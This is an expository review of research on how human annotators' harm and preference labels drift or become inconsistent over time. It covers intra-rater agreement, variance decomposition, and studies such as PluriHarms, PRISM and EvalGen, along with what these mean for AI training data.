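The simplest test of drift is to give a rater the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should measure how stable labels are by reporting intra-rater agreement alongside the usual agreement between raters. A few preference datasets happen to contain repeated items, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of labeling.

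Gavin Abercrombie also led a 2023 experiment on repeated hate speech labels, the closest study to a direct test of whether harm labels shift. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, summarize its result as a decline in intra-rater agreement over time. Mou and colleagues cite it as evidence that one annotator's judgments can shift between sessions. The decline doesn't show whether judgments moved in a particular direction, because agreement would fall if annotators became stricter or if they forgot their earlier answers and decided doubtful cases afresh. The safe reading is that annotators become less consistent as the gap between sessions grows.

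Markiewicz and colleagues ran a more detailed test. They hired 25 annotators, ten of them psychologists or communication experts and the rest teachers, parents and adolescents. The annotators read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. For each dialogue, they marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, appeared and described the intentions and likely consequences. Each person labeled 30 dialogues in the first week and 174 or 175 others over the next two weeks, then labeled the first 30 again from scratch.

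On average, annotators kept only about 65% of their original labels the second time. They replaced the rest with an almost equal number of new ones, so the total number of techniques they marked barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816.

The stable total also combines opposite changes in two groups. The experts' rate rose from 2.06 to 2.29 techniques per dialogue (about 70 more labels), while the others' rate fell from 2.68 to 2.51 (about 75 fewer). Markiewicz and colleagues don't report these changes as statistically significant, so they may be chance. Still, they illustrate how opposite changes can cancel out in the kind of figure a client is most likely to monitor.

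Some techniques moved much more than others.

| Technique | Share of original labels kept |
|---|---|
| Door-in-the-face (a large request, then a smaller one) | 75% |
| Show disappointment | 75% |
| Flattery | 74.5% |
| Give to take | 71.2% |
| Liking | 40.8% |

Techniques that involve a recognizable action kept most of their labels, but "liking", which depends on the tone of a relationship, lost most of its labels. The most common substitution was from "liking" to "labeling", a technique in which the speaker tells the teenager what kind of person they are. Overall, annotators used "liking" 25% less often than before and "labeling" 46% more often. This part of the change went mainly in one direction, so it looks like drift in the boundary between two neighboring categories. A harm rater might similarly shift, gradually, from calling responses "insensitive" to calling them "discriminatory".

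In interviews, annotators described several changes that would lead them to label more remarks as harmful. They reinterpreted ironic remarks as manipulation and began to look for hidden intent in statements that had seemed neutral. Most said their ratings had moved from the middle of the scale toward the ends, but one found later dialogues more ambiguous. The annotators' recorded certainty also rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and their time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes.

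The annotators' labels were unstable despite their confidence. Each annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement between annotators was lower and barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.33. The annotators therefore didn't converge on a common standard, even though most felt they had learned a great deal.

The cause of this shift is uncertain for two reasons. After the first 30 dialogues, the researchers held a session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. They avoided discussing particular texts, but the session could still have changed how people used the labels. The researchers also didn't have annotators repeat the task after a short gap, such as the next day. Annotators would have dropped some of the 35% of labels even overnight, and without that comparison we can't tell how many.

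More detailed instructions don't always reduce this inconsistency. *Disambiguating Sentiment Annotation* compared two groups of 53 crowd workers, one given detailed instructions and the other minimal ones. Both labeled 252 sentences chosen because they were hard to interpret. The workers with detailed instructions were no more consistent, either with one another or with themselves. The study covered only sentiment in deliberately difficult sentences, so it doesn't show that guidelines are useless for labeling harm, but vague guidelines are evidently not the only reason people change their minds.

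### Agreement over a long project

Most projects contain no repeated items, so researchers often track agreement between raters from batch to batch. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, tracked it for tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three students, all native speakers, labeled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They began with a training set of 65 tweets and then labeled seven batches of 500.

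Agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa that corrects for guessing, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes that two people guessing among five labels will agree 20% of the time, so these values correspond to any two students giving the same label to about 94% of the tweets at the start and 68% at the end. The overall kappa of 0.76 still counted as "excellent" by the usual convention. Agreement also declined across batches in an earlier project in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but its researchers didn't look into the reasons.

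Most of the disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Abdulmumin and colleagues counted 1,448 of these, compared with 420 between positive and neutral, the next most common pair. They attribute many of the negative-neutral disagreements to indirect or ironic political comments, which can pass for statements of fact. Neutral borders on negative much as harmless borders on harmful, so small differences in where the students drew the line would produce this pattern. Neither the length of a tweet nor how clearly it was in Setswana had much effect on disagreement.

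Speed didn't explain the decline either. The students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students' pace had leveled off.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for "autopilot", in which a bored annotator repeats the same label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, most consistently for two of the three students. Runs of five or more also became more common. This may be weak evidence of boredom, because longer runs could also result from a change in where the students drew the line between labels. The final labels of the whole dataset were 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral,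 and shuffling them would give an average run of about 1.6. A student who came to call 60% of the tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would have average runs of about 1.85 while paying full attention.

The time between the three students' labels for a tweet was the strongest predictor of their agreement. The last column is calculated from kappa.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Pairs of students who agreed |
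|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the growing gaps to the university calendar. The first three batches fell in ordinary lecture weeks, the fifth coincided with tests and deadlines, and the last ran for a month toward the end of the semester. By then, the students labeled the same tweet more than 20 days apart on average.

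The students' standards may have changed during those gaps, but there are other possible explanations. The batches with short gaps were also the earliest, when the students had just trained together and discussed their disagreements, so the length of the gap may partly reflect the weeks since training. The students may also have compared notes, which would have raised their agreement whatever their individual standards were. Agreement of 98% is remarkably high for a judgment that depends on irony, and students who repeatedly labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together. The protocol called for them to work independently, without access to each other's labels.

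The decline in agreement is large and hard to dismiss, but it is unclear what changed in the labeling, because moved boundaries, lost sensitivity and inconsistency would all lower agreement. A steady rise in one student's share of negative labels while another's stayed flat would suggest a moved boundary. Abdulmumin and colleagues released the labels with their timestamps, so other researchers can check for this pattern.

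### Desensitization and strain

People who read hateful or violent material every day may react to it less strongly over time, which psychologists call desensitization. They may also become distressed or exhausted. Both are concerns for the workers' wellbeing, but they affect the data only if they change how workers label, and desensitization could change labels differently than distress or exhaustion.

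Signal detection theory shows that desensitization is hard to recognize because it can make a rater either more lenient or less accurate. Suppose a rater has a sensitivity (d') of 1.5 and a boundary of 0.75, and everything they read comes to feel a fifth less severe. If the random part of their reactions also shrinks by a fifth, they will behave as if the boundary had risen to 0.94, with the same sensitivity. They will catch 71% of harmful items instead of 77%, and wrongly flag 17% of harmless ones instead of 23%. If the random part stays as large as before, their sensitivity will fall to 1.2. They will catch 67% of harmful items and still wrongly flag 23% of harmless ones.

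Beck found that annotators flag less hate speech as a task goes on. Desensitization would produce this decline, but so would boredom or contrast. In laboratory work, descriptions of traumatic events narrowed people's concept of trauma, which also fits desensitization but has the same ambiguity. To establish desensitization, researchers would need to measure emotional reactions as well as labels, and show that people flag less as their reactions weaken.

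Comparing experienced moderators with new ones wouldn't be enough to measure drift, because people who find the work unbearable tend to leave, and those who stay may have had a high threshold for harm from the first day. Lasting differences between people are large enough to cause this problem. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), 109 annotators labeled misogynistic tweets. Their political leanings, personality and sexist attitudes were related to how often they agreed with experts and what share of tweets they flagged. The researchers also interviewed nine crowd workers about how working conditions, including terms of employment, could bias their labels. Such interviews can help identify possible causes, but they can't measure how far a worker's threshold moved.

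Markiewicz and colleagues recorded both strain and labels for the same annotators, who filled in a standard workload questionnaire after the first round and again after the last. Their average workload score rose from 50.8 to 60.6. They reported more effort, time pressure and frustration, and rated their own performance lower. Yet the total number of techniques they marked stayed almost the same, and agreement between annotators didn't fall.

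Strain can therefore rise without an obvious effect on the labels, at least over a month of work on dialogues about manipulation. The dialogues were much milder than what moderators of violent or sexual material see, and 25 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. But the result is a reason not to treat annotators' well-being as proof of how good or bad their data is, since a third of their labels changed and their strain scores would not have revealed it.

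## How can drift be told apart from disagreement between raters?

Two raters may disagree about a response because they have different standards or because one of them misread it. If one labeled it in March and the other in June, the whole team may also have become stricter in between. To measure drift, an analyst has to separate change over time from everything else that makes labels differ.

### The parts of a score

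Statisticians treat each score as a sum:

score = average + item + rater + rater-by-item + time + residual

The item part is how harmful raters in general find this response compared with others. The rater part is how strict this rater is overall. The rater-by-item part is this rater's lasting reactions to particular responses. A nurse, for example, might be strict about medical advice and relaxed about everything else. The time part is drift, whether in one rater or the whole team. The residual is random inconsistency, which would come out differently if the rater forgot the response and scored it again a minute later. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, so each accounts for a share of it.

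Most datasets contain only one score per rater for each item, too few to separate the last three parts. Suppose two raters score three responses for harm from 0 to 100: a crude joke, a careless tip about painkillers and instructions for picking a lock. Rater A gives them 20, 40 and 60, and would give the same scores in any week. Rater B scores the joke and the tip in week 1, also at 20 and 40, and the lock-picking instructions in week 5, at 75. There are three possible explanations for B's extra 15 points, and the table shows the scores each would predict if B had scored all three responses in both weeks.

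| Explanation | Joke, week 1 | Tip, week 1 | Lock, week 1 | Joke, week 5 | Tip, week 5 | Lock, week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has always been stricter about lock-picking (rater-by-item) | 20 | 40 | 75 | 20 | 40 | 75 |
| B has become stricter (time) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 55 | 75 |
| B's score was a one-off (residual) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 75 |

All three rows match the scores on record. An analyst with all six scores could tell them apart, except that the last row could also mean B had become stricter about lock-picking alone. Checking that would take more responses about lock-picking or a third session.

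Showing each rater the items in a different random order can partly replace repeated items. Some raters then judge each item early and others judge it late, so lasting differences between raters roughly cancel out and a shared trend becomes visible. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used this design to study ratings of the quality of chatbot responses, after offensive ones were screened out. Participants rated 20 pairs of responses, presented either as text or as speech. They got faster during the session, but their average ratings didn't drift. A text session took under half an hour, so the result may not hold for weeks of work, and the average would have hidden individual shifts in opposite directions.

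Broukhim and colleagues also estimated that, for written responses, differences between items accounted for 24% of the variance in a single rater's scores. The other 76% combined differences in strictness, rater-by-item differences and random inconsistency. Averaging the scores of about nine raters cuts that second part to a ninth, which raises the items' share of the variance in the averaged score to 74%.

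### Why self-agreement limits agreement with others

Suppose two raters have the same standard for harm, but each departs from it at random on 20% of items. With yes-or-no labels, they agree when both follow the standard or both depart from it, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If one of them labeled the same items twice, the two sets of labels would also match 68% of the time. Two raters can therefore agree on only 68% of items without disagreeing about what counts as harm.

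Broukhim and colleagues cite 63% agreement for an earlier set of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters who shared one standard would produce that figure if each departed from the standard at random about 24.5% of the time. Perfectly consistent raters would also produce it if they had lasting disagreements about 37% of the items. The two cases need different remedies, and only intra-rater agreement can distinguish them.

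For scores on a scale, psychologists who design tests use a similar limit:

highest correlation between A and B = √(A's retest correlation × B's retest correlation)

A retest correlation compares a rater's scores for the same items on two occasions. If two raters each have a retest correlation of 0.6, their scores can't correlate with each other above 0.6, even if they have identical standards. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then imply that their underlying judgments correlate at 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83. The limit holds only if the raters' random errors are unrelated, which may not be true if both see the items in the same order.

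In the month-long study of manipulative dialogues by Markiewicz and colleagues, annotators' agreement was 0.44 with themselves and about 0.32 with one another. The formula applies only loosely because these figures are not correlations, but dividing 0.32 by 0.44 gives 0.73, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between annotators was inconsistency or change within each annotator.

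### Lasting differences in harm ratings

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete set of overlapping harm scores. In that study, 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. A language model had written variants of each original request at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers took most of the prompts from the middle levels.

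Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in scores. Participants' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Participants who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm scores, while those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

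Traits capture only some of the differences between raters, because two people of the same age and politics can still disagree. Li and colleagues captured more of them in another test, which used the language model GPT-4.1 to predict a person's scores. Its predictions were off by 19 points on average when it was given some of that person's other scores, and by 25 when it was given scores averaged over everyone. People therefore had personal patterns that carried over from one prompt to another. But they did the whole task in about an hour, so a bad mood that day would look the same as a lasting standard.

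Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analyzed four datasets of labels for hate speech, offensiveness and toxicity, with more than 205,000 labels in total. Their model gave every annotator and every text its own baseline. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no annotator trait had a reliable effect on its own. An earlier analysis of one of these two, POPQUORN, had found such effects, perhaps because it lacked individual baselines. Without them, fifty labels from one strict older man count as fifty separate pieces of evidence about older men.

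Combinations of rater trait and text did affect scores. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older annotators' scores more than younger annotators' scores. Such rater-by-item differences can look like drift. If a client's queue moved from polite arguments to posts full of slurs, older raters' scores would rise more than younger raters' scores, and the older raters would seem to have become stricter. The patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a client couldn't simply use a correction from published work.

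PRISM covers more countries but makes it harder to separate differences between raters from differences between items. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Most of them talked to chatbots and scored the responses from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guideline for what makes a response good. The chatbots' rankings varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall.

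PRISM participants scored responses to their own prompts, so a harsh rater is hard to distinguish from one whose questions got poor answers. Kirk and colleagues partly address this by looking at people who happened to ask the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Differences between people persisted in such groups. In DICES, an earlier dataset that Kirk and colleagues cite, several raters judged each conversation, which avoids the problem. DICES also includes the raters' demographics.

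The table shows what these studies offer to someone looking for drift.

| Data | Raters per item | Order or time | Same rater, same item again |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Usually one | Turn and completion time, but not the order on screen | A few, by chance |
| PluriHarms | 100 | A different random order for each person | No |
| Broukhim and colleagues | About nine | Position in the session, and which response came first | No |
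| Maurer and colleagues | At least three | Comparison of batches, but no term for time | No |

None of these projects was designed to have raters judge the same item again days or weeks later. Their data can show that raters differ, but not how much of that difference would remain a month later.

### Conflicting scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms by using a language model to measure how similar the prompts were. They counted one person's scores for two similar items as conflicting if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

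| Dataset | Similar pairs | Conflicting scores | Share | Conflict rate of the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The share of PRISM pairs that conflict depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, and 54.9% of those conflict. The average PRISM gap they report, 23.7 points, also fits the higher rate better, because if four-fifths of the gaps were under 15 points, the rest would have to average nearly 60 points or more.

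Similar items can deserve different scores, so many of these conflicts are not contradictions. Of the 136 conflicts in PRISM, 135 involve identical prompts, but only 65 of those also involve identical responses. In the other 70, the participant scored two different responses to the same prompt, and a better response should get a higher score.

The 673 cases in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of the pairs to be equivalent and considered one prompt worse in each of the other four. In one of those four, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. By the researchers' own classification, annotators gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score in 106 cases. In those cases, which make up 44% of the 240 conflicts, the annotators did what the researchers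 thought correct.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. A person's scores for the two items in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

But the average scores for the two reactor requests also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Purely random inconsistency would have left the averages about equal, so the wording seems to have moved many people's scores in the same direction. One version includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the other refers to maximizing power output, which sounds more like engineering. When a score is treated as a sum of parts, a shared reaction to wording belongs to the item's part rather than to drift, even if it may be a poor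 reason for a harm score.

### The 44 identical repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The two scores in each case differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers then sorted the cases by the most plausible explanation.

| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
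| Non-attitude (the person has no preference to express) | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference (the person forms a judgment on the spot) | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

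The idea of non-attitudes comes from research on public opinion. In 1964, Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. The idea of constructed preferences comes from Slovic and other decision-making researchers, who found that people often build a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind.

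Someone without an attitude has no standard that could drift, so their scores mostly add to the residual. A constructed preference can drift if the considerations that come to mind change in a lasting way. For example, a rater might see a neutral answer about Kanye as balanced one day and evasive another. If the client then circulated several examples of evasive answers, the rater might think of evasiveness every time, and their scores for neutral answers would fall and stay low.

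The 44 cases don't show how common inconsistency is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them from pairs with gaps of at least 15 points, so every case is inconsistent and the average gap of 35 points is inflated. Estimating the rate would also require the identical repeats that got similar scores. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers' view of greetings and thanks was likely to put all 18 cases with such content among the non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

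Some of the repeats may come from a single turn. In turns after the first, PRISM participants scored two responses from the same model, so if the model produced the same text twice, they scored it twice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) shows that duplicates do occur within a turn, counting 25 opening turns in PRISM in which two versions of Claude gave identical answers. A participant who scores two such copies differently is inconsistent, or is perhaps marking down the copy, but their standard has had no time to drift.

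Drift also has a direction, but Ghafouri and colleagues measured only the size of each gap, so a fall from 87 to 54 counts the same as a rise from 54 to 87. If participants were becoming harder to please, their later scores would usually be lower. PRISM includes when each conversation ended, so researchers could check this for repeats in different conversations. They would probably be testing for drift within about an hour, since the task took participants 70 minutes on average.

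### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that in PluriHarms, less consistent annotators gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of annotators scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If this is right, inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out in a large dataset, because less consistent annotators are also more lenient.

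PluriHarms contains no repeats, so the researchers had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the annotator's scores

A low ratio means that the annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about gun laws and 95 to a request for help smuggling guns is making a sensible distinction, even though it raises the ratio.

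The limits of the scale alone could produce the correlation. Suppose three annotators see the same ten prompts, five about weapons and five milder ones on other subjects. They rank the prompts in the same order and never contradict themselves. The strict annotator scores each prompt 40 points higher than the middle annotator, and the lenient one scores it 40 points lower, except where scores are capped at 0 or 100.

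| Annotator | Weapons prompts | Milder prompts | Average | Ratio for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 85 | 0 |
| Middle | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 55 | 0.27 |
| Lenient | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 21 | 0.48 |

The strict annotator seems perfectly consistent only because the top of the scale hides the differences between the weapons prompts. The lenient annotator seems the least consistent, although all three annotators would give the same scores again. This example doesn't prove that the scale explains the whole correlation in PluriHarms, but the ratio can't rule out that explanation.

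The same problem affects the most striking result. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Removing the inconsistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%, compared with draws from everyone. Drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The reported 18.6% is close to the sum of the two counts, 28 labels or 18.7%.

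Even 11.3% is hard to interpret without a comparison. PluriHarms includes many borderline prompts by design, and removing any half of the annotators, even a random half, could flip their majority labels. The shift in average scores also needs careful interpretation, because if the two halves are equal in size and their averages differ by 13.2 points, removing the lower-scoring half raises the overall average by 6.6 points.

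A client who screened raters with this ratio would probably remove mostly lenient ones. As with turnover, the share of items flagged would then rise even if no rater had drifted. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict the ratio, so a client couldn't use those traits in place of repeated items.

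### Another meaning of "helpful"

A rater can be consistent and still measure something the client didn't ask about. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job, and one response lists the benefits they can claim while the other consoles them. The first rater will always prefer the list and the second will always prefer the consolation, so both would score 100% on a test of intra-rater agreement.

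The two raters' disagreement is part of the rater-by-item variation, because it appears only when being informative conflicts with being supportive. They might agree completely about answers to a programming question. Psychologists say that a rating question like the one these raters were asked lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it doesn't measure the same thing in everyone who answers it.

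The same problem can arise with harm. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, collected 98 definitions of hate speech, interviewed seven researchers and had ten experts sort the elements they found. They identified eight aspects of hate speech, including the speaker's intention, the target, the content and the impact. Similarly, one harm rater may consider what the user intends, while another considers what a reader could do with the answer. Giving raters a written definition doesn't necessarily make them agree. Sang and Stanton cite an experiment in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved only partly toward it, and agreement between them was very low.

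When two raters mean different things by "harm", their disagreement can look like drift if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose they always disagree about emotional prompts and agree about 90% of the others. If 10% of the prompts are emotional in the first month, the raters agree 81% of the time. If that share rises to 40% in the second month, their agreement falls to 54%, although neither rater's concept of harm has changed.

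A rater's meaning can also drift. After a few discussions with colleagues, the first rater might decide that a distressed user needs consolation. The rater's preferences would then flip on emotional prompts but not on programming questions, so an analyst who repeated only programming questions would miss the change.

The remedy depends on why raters disagree. If they understand "helpful" in the same way but have different values, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a developer might model their preferences separately. If they understand the word differently, the client should first clarify what it means. Showing raters the same items again won't reveal which is the case, since both kinds of rater answer consistently. An analyst would have to compare how raters respond to different kinds of prompt, or ask them what they think "helpful" means.

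## When is a changed concept an improvement?

A rater who labels a response "safe" in March and "harmful" in June may have been wrong in March. For example, they might pass instructions for mixing cleaning products, then learn from another response that some of these mixtures give off toxic gas. If they then flag any such instructions that lack a warning, they have learned something about harm. This still counts as drift, but the client may welcome the change.

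### Learning by labeling

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) gave the name "concept evolution" to changes in what a labeler takes a category to mean. People refine a category as they meet cases they hadn't thought about. Amershi's 2016 talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, used the example of someone sorting items into "cat" and "not cat" who comes across lions and cat posters. The labeler has to decide what to do with them, and the decision becomes part of the concept.

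Amershi also described an experiment in which nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. For six of the nine, the changes were significant on a test of symmetry, which checks whether changes lean in one direction and so distinguishes drift from random inconsistency. If there were only two labels and a person changed the label on 37 pages, about the average, at least 25 of those changes would have to go the same way to reach the usual significance threshold.

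The experiment doesn't show that the second set of labels was better. The experts may have refined their concepts during the first session, or they may have forgotten where they had drawn the line and drawn it somewhere else.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people's criteria change as they worked. Nine software practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks for a language model's outputs. In the task provided, the model had to list the people, companies and other entities named in 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and thought aloud in sessions of about an hour.

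Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found this helpful, but they too kept refining their criteria.

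Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle criteria before judging outputs. Their study of nine people doing one short task can't establish such a general claim, though the claim fits what Kulesza and colleagues found. The criteria might have settled with more time, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it. They compare grading to the law, where new questions keep coming up with new cases.

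Unlike hired raters, their participants also set their own goals. A developer was free to decide that "most" was good enough, but a rater who did so would be changing the client's rule.

### Learning from outputs or adapting to them?

Later tools are designed on the assumption that criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, introduces *Attune*, which scores text with language models and is built on the premise that people discover their criteria by working through outputs. But people who reinterpret a criterion to suit the outputs may also be lowering their standards to match what the model happens to produce.

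Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, a study presented at a conference in 2026. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for judging a chatbot's answers. Participants wrote their first criteria after seeing only the user's request, then revised them after reading three answers.

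Before seeing any answers, the experts drew on their training. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. After reading the answers, experts added criteria that corrected errors, but also many about layout and tone. When one answer opened with the statement that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion requiring that statement "right away". Criteria from experts, lay people and language models all began to require features that were already in the answers.

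Szymanski and colleagues wonder whether changes in raters' criteria are real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples. They couldn't determine which, because they had no independent measure of which criteria were better. Their study does show that agreement among raters is poor evidence of learning. Raters who all read the same outputs may move in the same direction because of what those outputs have in common.

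Some apparent changes of mind may be random inconsistency rather than learning or adaptation. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The scores had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two ratings. The average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the relative importance of qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same. Despite the study's title, most of the change looks random rather than the result of a new principle.

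### The case for a fixed standard

Even a real improvement in a rater's concept of harm can damage a dataset if it happens partway through labeling. Suppose a batch of 1,000 responses includes 50 that explain how to mix cleaning products but give no safety warning, spread evenly through the queue. The rater labels them harmless at first but changes their mind after 400 items. The batch then contains 20 labeled harmless and 30 labeled harmful. Anyone who pools the labels will conclude that these responses are borderline, although the rater was never undecided about them. Relabeling the first 20 would fix the problem, but only if someone notices it.

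One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study chose consistency instead, and twice gave an output a bad grade, without believing it was bad, to match earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "good labeling practice, perhaps, but not good for alignment", since an automatic check built on those grades would enforce a standard the participant no longer held.

Consistency also matters to the people a rule affects. If two users post the same sentence a month apart and a platform removes only the second post, the second user can fairly complain, even if the stricter judgment is wiser. The platform could answer by announcing a new rule, but it has no good answer if only a moderator's mind changed. Shankar and colleagues use the law to show that criteria keep developing, and the law also supports this point, because courts usually explain publicly why they are departing from an earlier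 decision.

Raters can keep learning under a fixed standard. They can report a new kind of harm while still applying the current guideline, and the client can then revise the guideline and have the affected items relabeled. A client who simply rejects unusual labels would lose this information. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) warn in *Revolt* that when guidelines are incomplete, screening out poor workers can also exclude honest ones who read the concept differently.

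### An error under one aim, data under another

Whether a shift is an error depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, where the client wants raters to apply one written standard, from descriptive annotation, where the client wants to know what the raters themselves think.

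An experiment illustrated the difference by giving three groups of 20 annotators different instructions for labeling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

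The annotators in the last group were supposed to apply a standard, but they agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinions. A client who supplies a short definition and expects consistent labels will probably get personal opinions instead. The experiment took place at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether detailed guidelines also prevent drift.

Suppose a rater gradually comes to see jokes about drunk driving as harmful. In a prescriptive project whose guideline permits such jokes, the new labels are errors. If the guideline forbids them, the old labels were errors and the rater now understands the rule. In a descriptive project, both sets of labels are correct records of what the rater thought at the time, and the change itself may be worth studying. The change is still an error if it happened only because the rater was tired or had just read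 a long run of harmless responses. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that without a correct answer, it is hard to distinguish a real difference in belief from a mistake.

Röttger and colleagues consider neither aim better in general, but they argue that dataset creators should choose one. For moderation, the choice is fairly clear. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for a moderation system, and Röttger and colleagues point out that people can examine and challenge a written rule. Drift weakens that benefit because the rule no longer describes raters' decisions.

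Preference data is harder to classify. In 2022, Anthropic let its raters interpret "harmless" for themselves, which is close to descriptive annotation. But training one reward model on all their answers treats those answers as evidence of a single standard. If the raters had changed their minds partway through, each new label would have been a valid opinion, but the pooled data would have mixed two standards.

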